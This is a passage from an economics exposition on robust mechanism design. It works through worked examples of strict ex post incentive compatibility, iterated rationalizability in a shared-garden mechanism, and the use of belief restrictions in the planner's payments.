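Refuting a deception works as it does under weak IRM, except that the whistle-blower must gain from complaining no matter what it believes about the others' true types. The condition is necessary, and it is sufficient if agents are never indifferent among all the plans available to them.

The condition implies a strict form of ex post incentive compatibility. If replacing t_i with t′_i changes the outcome for *some* types of the others, then t_i must strictly prefer honesty to this lie for *all* types of the others. Suppose a planner wants to give an object to the higher of two bidders for a price equal to the other's value. Bidder 1 values it at 30 or 40, and bidder 2 at 35 or 90. If bidder 1 values the object at 30 but is certain that bidder 2 values it at 90, he expects to lose whether he is honest or pretends to value it at 40.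 Whatever the mechanism, a message that is rationalizable for 40 is then also rationalizable for 30. If bidder 2's value is in fact 35, sending that message wins bidder 1 the object even though bidder 2 values it more. This common auction rule therefore has no exact robust implementation, although bidding honestly is a dominant strategy.

A rule that always responds to an agent's type avoids this problem. The following example adapts one that Bergemann and Morris studied in 2009. Three neighbours each have a signal θ_i between 0 and 1, and value each unit of a shared garden at their own signal plus g times the sum of the other two. A garden of size x costs x²/2, so the best size is (1 + 2g) times the sum of the signals. The planner chooses this size on the basis of the reports, pays any costs that the neighbours do not cover, and charges a neighbour who reports r_i

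(1 + 2g)(g r_i R + r_i²/2),

where R is the sum of the others' reports. The neighbour's best report is

θ_i + g × (expected sum of the others' true signals − expected sum of their reports).

So honesty is best if the others are honest, whatever their signals. If g is 0.4 and a neighbour expects the other two to understate their signals by 0.2 each, the neighbour does best to exaggerate by 0.16 to compensate. If others can lie by at most d, the neighbour can justify a lie of at most 0.8d. Repeating this argument lowers the limit from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero, so only honest reports are rationalizable, whatever the neighbours believe about one another.

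If g is 0.6, the limit does not fall, and no other mechanism can help. A neighbour with signal 0 may claim to have signal 1, believing that the others both have signal 1 but that their reports add up to only 1/3. A unit of garden is then worth 1.2 to this neighbour, as it would be to an honest neighbour with signal 1 if the others' reports were true. Any request that would tempt the liar would also tempt the honest neighbour, so the planner cannot treat it as evidence of a lie. The threshold is g = 0.5, as it was for telling types apart in the auction with three bidders.

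If the solution has to be an equilibrium, the whistle-blower needs a single plan that is permitted for all its types at once, a stronger condition known as *strict* robust monotonicity. In an earlier paper, *Robust Implementation in General Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris describe the corresponding requirement as equivalent to Bayesian monotonicity on all type spaces. Kunimoto and Saran show that the weak and strict conditions coincide for responsive rules, and that the two kinds of implementation coincide for finite mechanisms. The two conditions can differ only for rules that sometimes ignore an agent's type. Kunimoto and Saran's 2021 version gives the example of a voter who is in the minority with either of two extreme views, so the winner is the same either way. That version also shows that their mechanism has equilibria in the type spaces that applied work typically uses, though not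 in some others.

Kunimoto and Saran's 2024 revision splits weak robust monotonicity into two parts that are easier to interpret. The first, strict ex post incentive compatibility, deters an agent from lying alone. The second, a preference-reversal condition, provides the whistle-blower.

### Which beliefs deserve the planner's attention

Weinstein and Yildiz argue for caution because a modeller, here the planner, can verify only finitely many orders of beliefs, and the agents themselves probably have not worked out the rest. But this makes the class of nearby types very large, and there are several reasons to consider a smaller one.

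One objection applies when an earlier stage really took place, such as a known lottery or a survey. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) call two models close only if they give similar probabilities to the possible states before anyone receives information. Neither e-mail model is close in this sense, since both give θ = 2/5 a probability of only 1/2. By this standard, there is a nearby model in which both shops must stay closed, but none in which both must open. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this for cases where such a stage took place, but reply that in most other cases the earlier stage is only a device for describing beliefs.

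Another objection, from Penta's *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (2013), is that the richness assumption drops essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which in many settings makes the test stricter than necessary. If the shopkeepers have common knowledge that opening alone never pays, for example, both staying closed is always an equilibrium. No change in their beliefs can then make opening the only rationalizable action, so one of the two e-mail results no longer holds. Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) similarly holds the agents' knowledge about payoffs fixed and studies when a structure theorem still applies to games with several stages.

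The objection is weaker against the blackout example, which needs no unusual payoffs but does need agents who reason through many layers. Rubbini notes that, according to a 2023 paper by Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues, requiring continuity adds little to the conditions for level-k implementation but a great deal to those for Bayesian equilibrium. This makes sense, because an agent who reasons only two or three steps ahead ignores differences at the fiftieth order of beliefs.

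For robust implementation, the planner can still assume a few facts about the agents' beliefs. Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, assume only that these beliefs satisfy some simple restrictions, for example on the average of the others' types. They use these restrictions to design payments that make each agent's best report depend less on what the others report.

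Their approach solves the garden problem with g = 0.6. Suppose that each neighbour, whatever their own signal, expects the other two signals to add up to 1 on average. The planner can then replace R in the payment with 1, so that a neighbour who reports r_i pays (1 + 2g)(g r_i + r_i²/2). The best report becomes

θ_i + g × (expected sum of the others' true signals − 1),

which is exactly θ_i. The others' reports no longer appear in it, so honesty is the only rationalizable choice after one round of deletion. The neighbours do not even need to know that the others are rational.

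The planner now depends on the average being right. A neighbour who expects a sum of 1.1 exaggerates by 0.06, a small error that the others have no reason to copy. If the signals are positively correlated, a neighbour with a high signal expects high signals from the others too, and the planner has to know the strength of the correlation to build it into the payment. With the original payments, honesty was an equilibrium whatever the neighbours believed. When g is below 0.5, those payments also make honesty the only rationalizable choice, so the planner has no reason to rely on the average.
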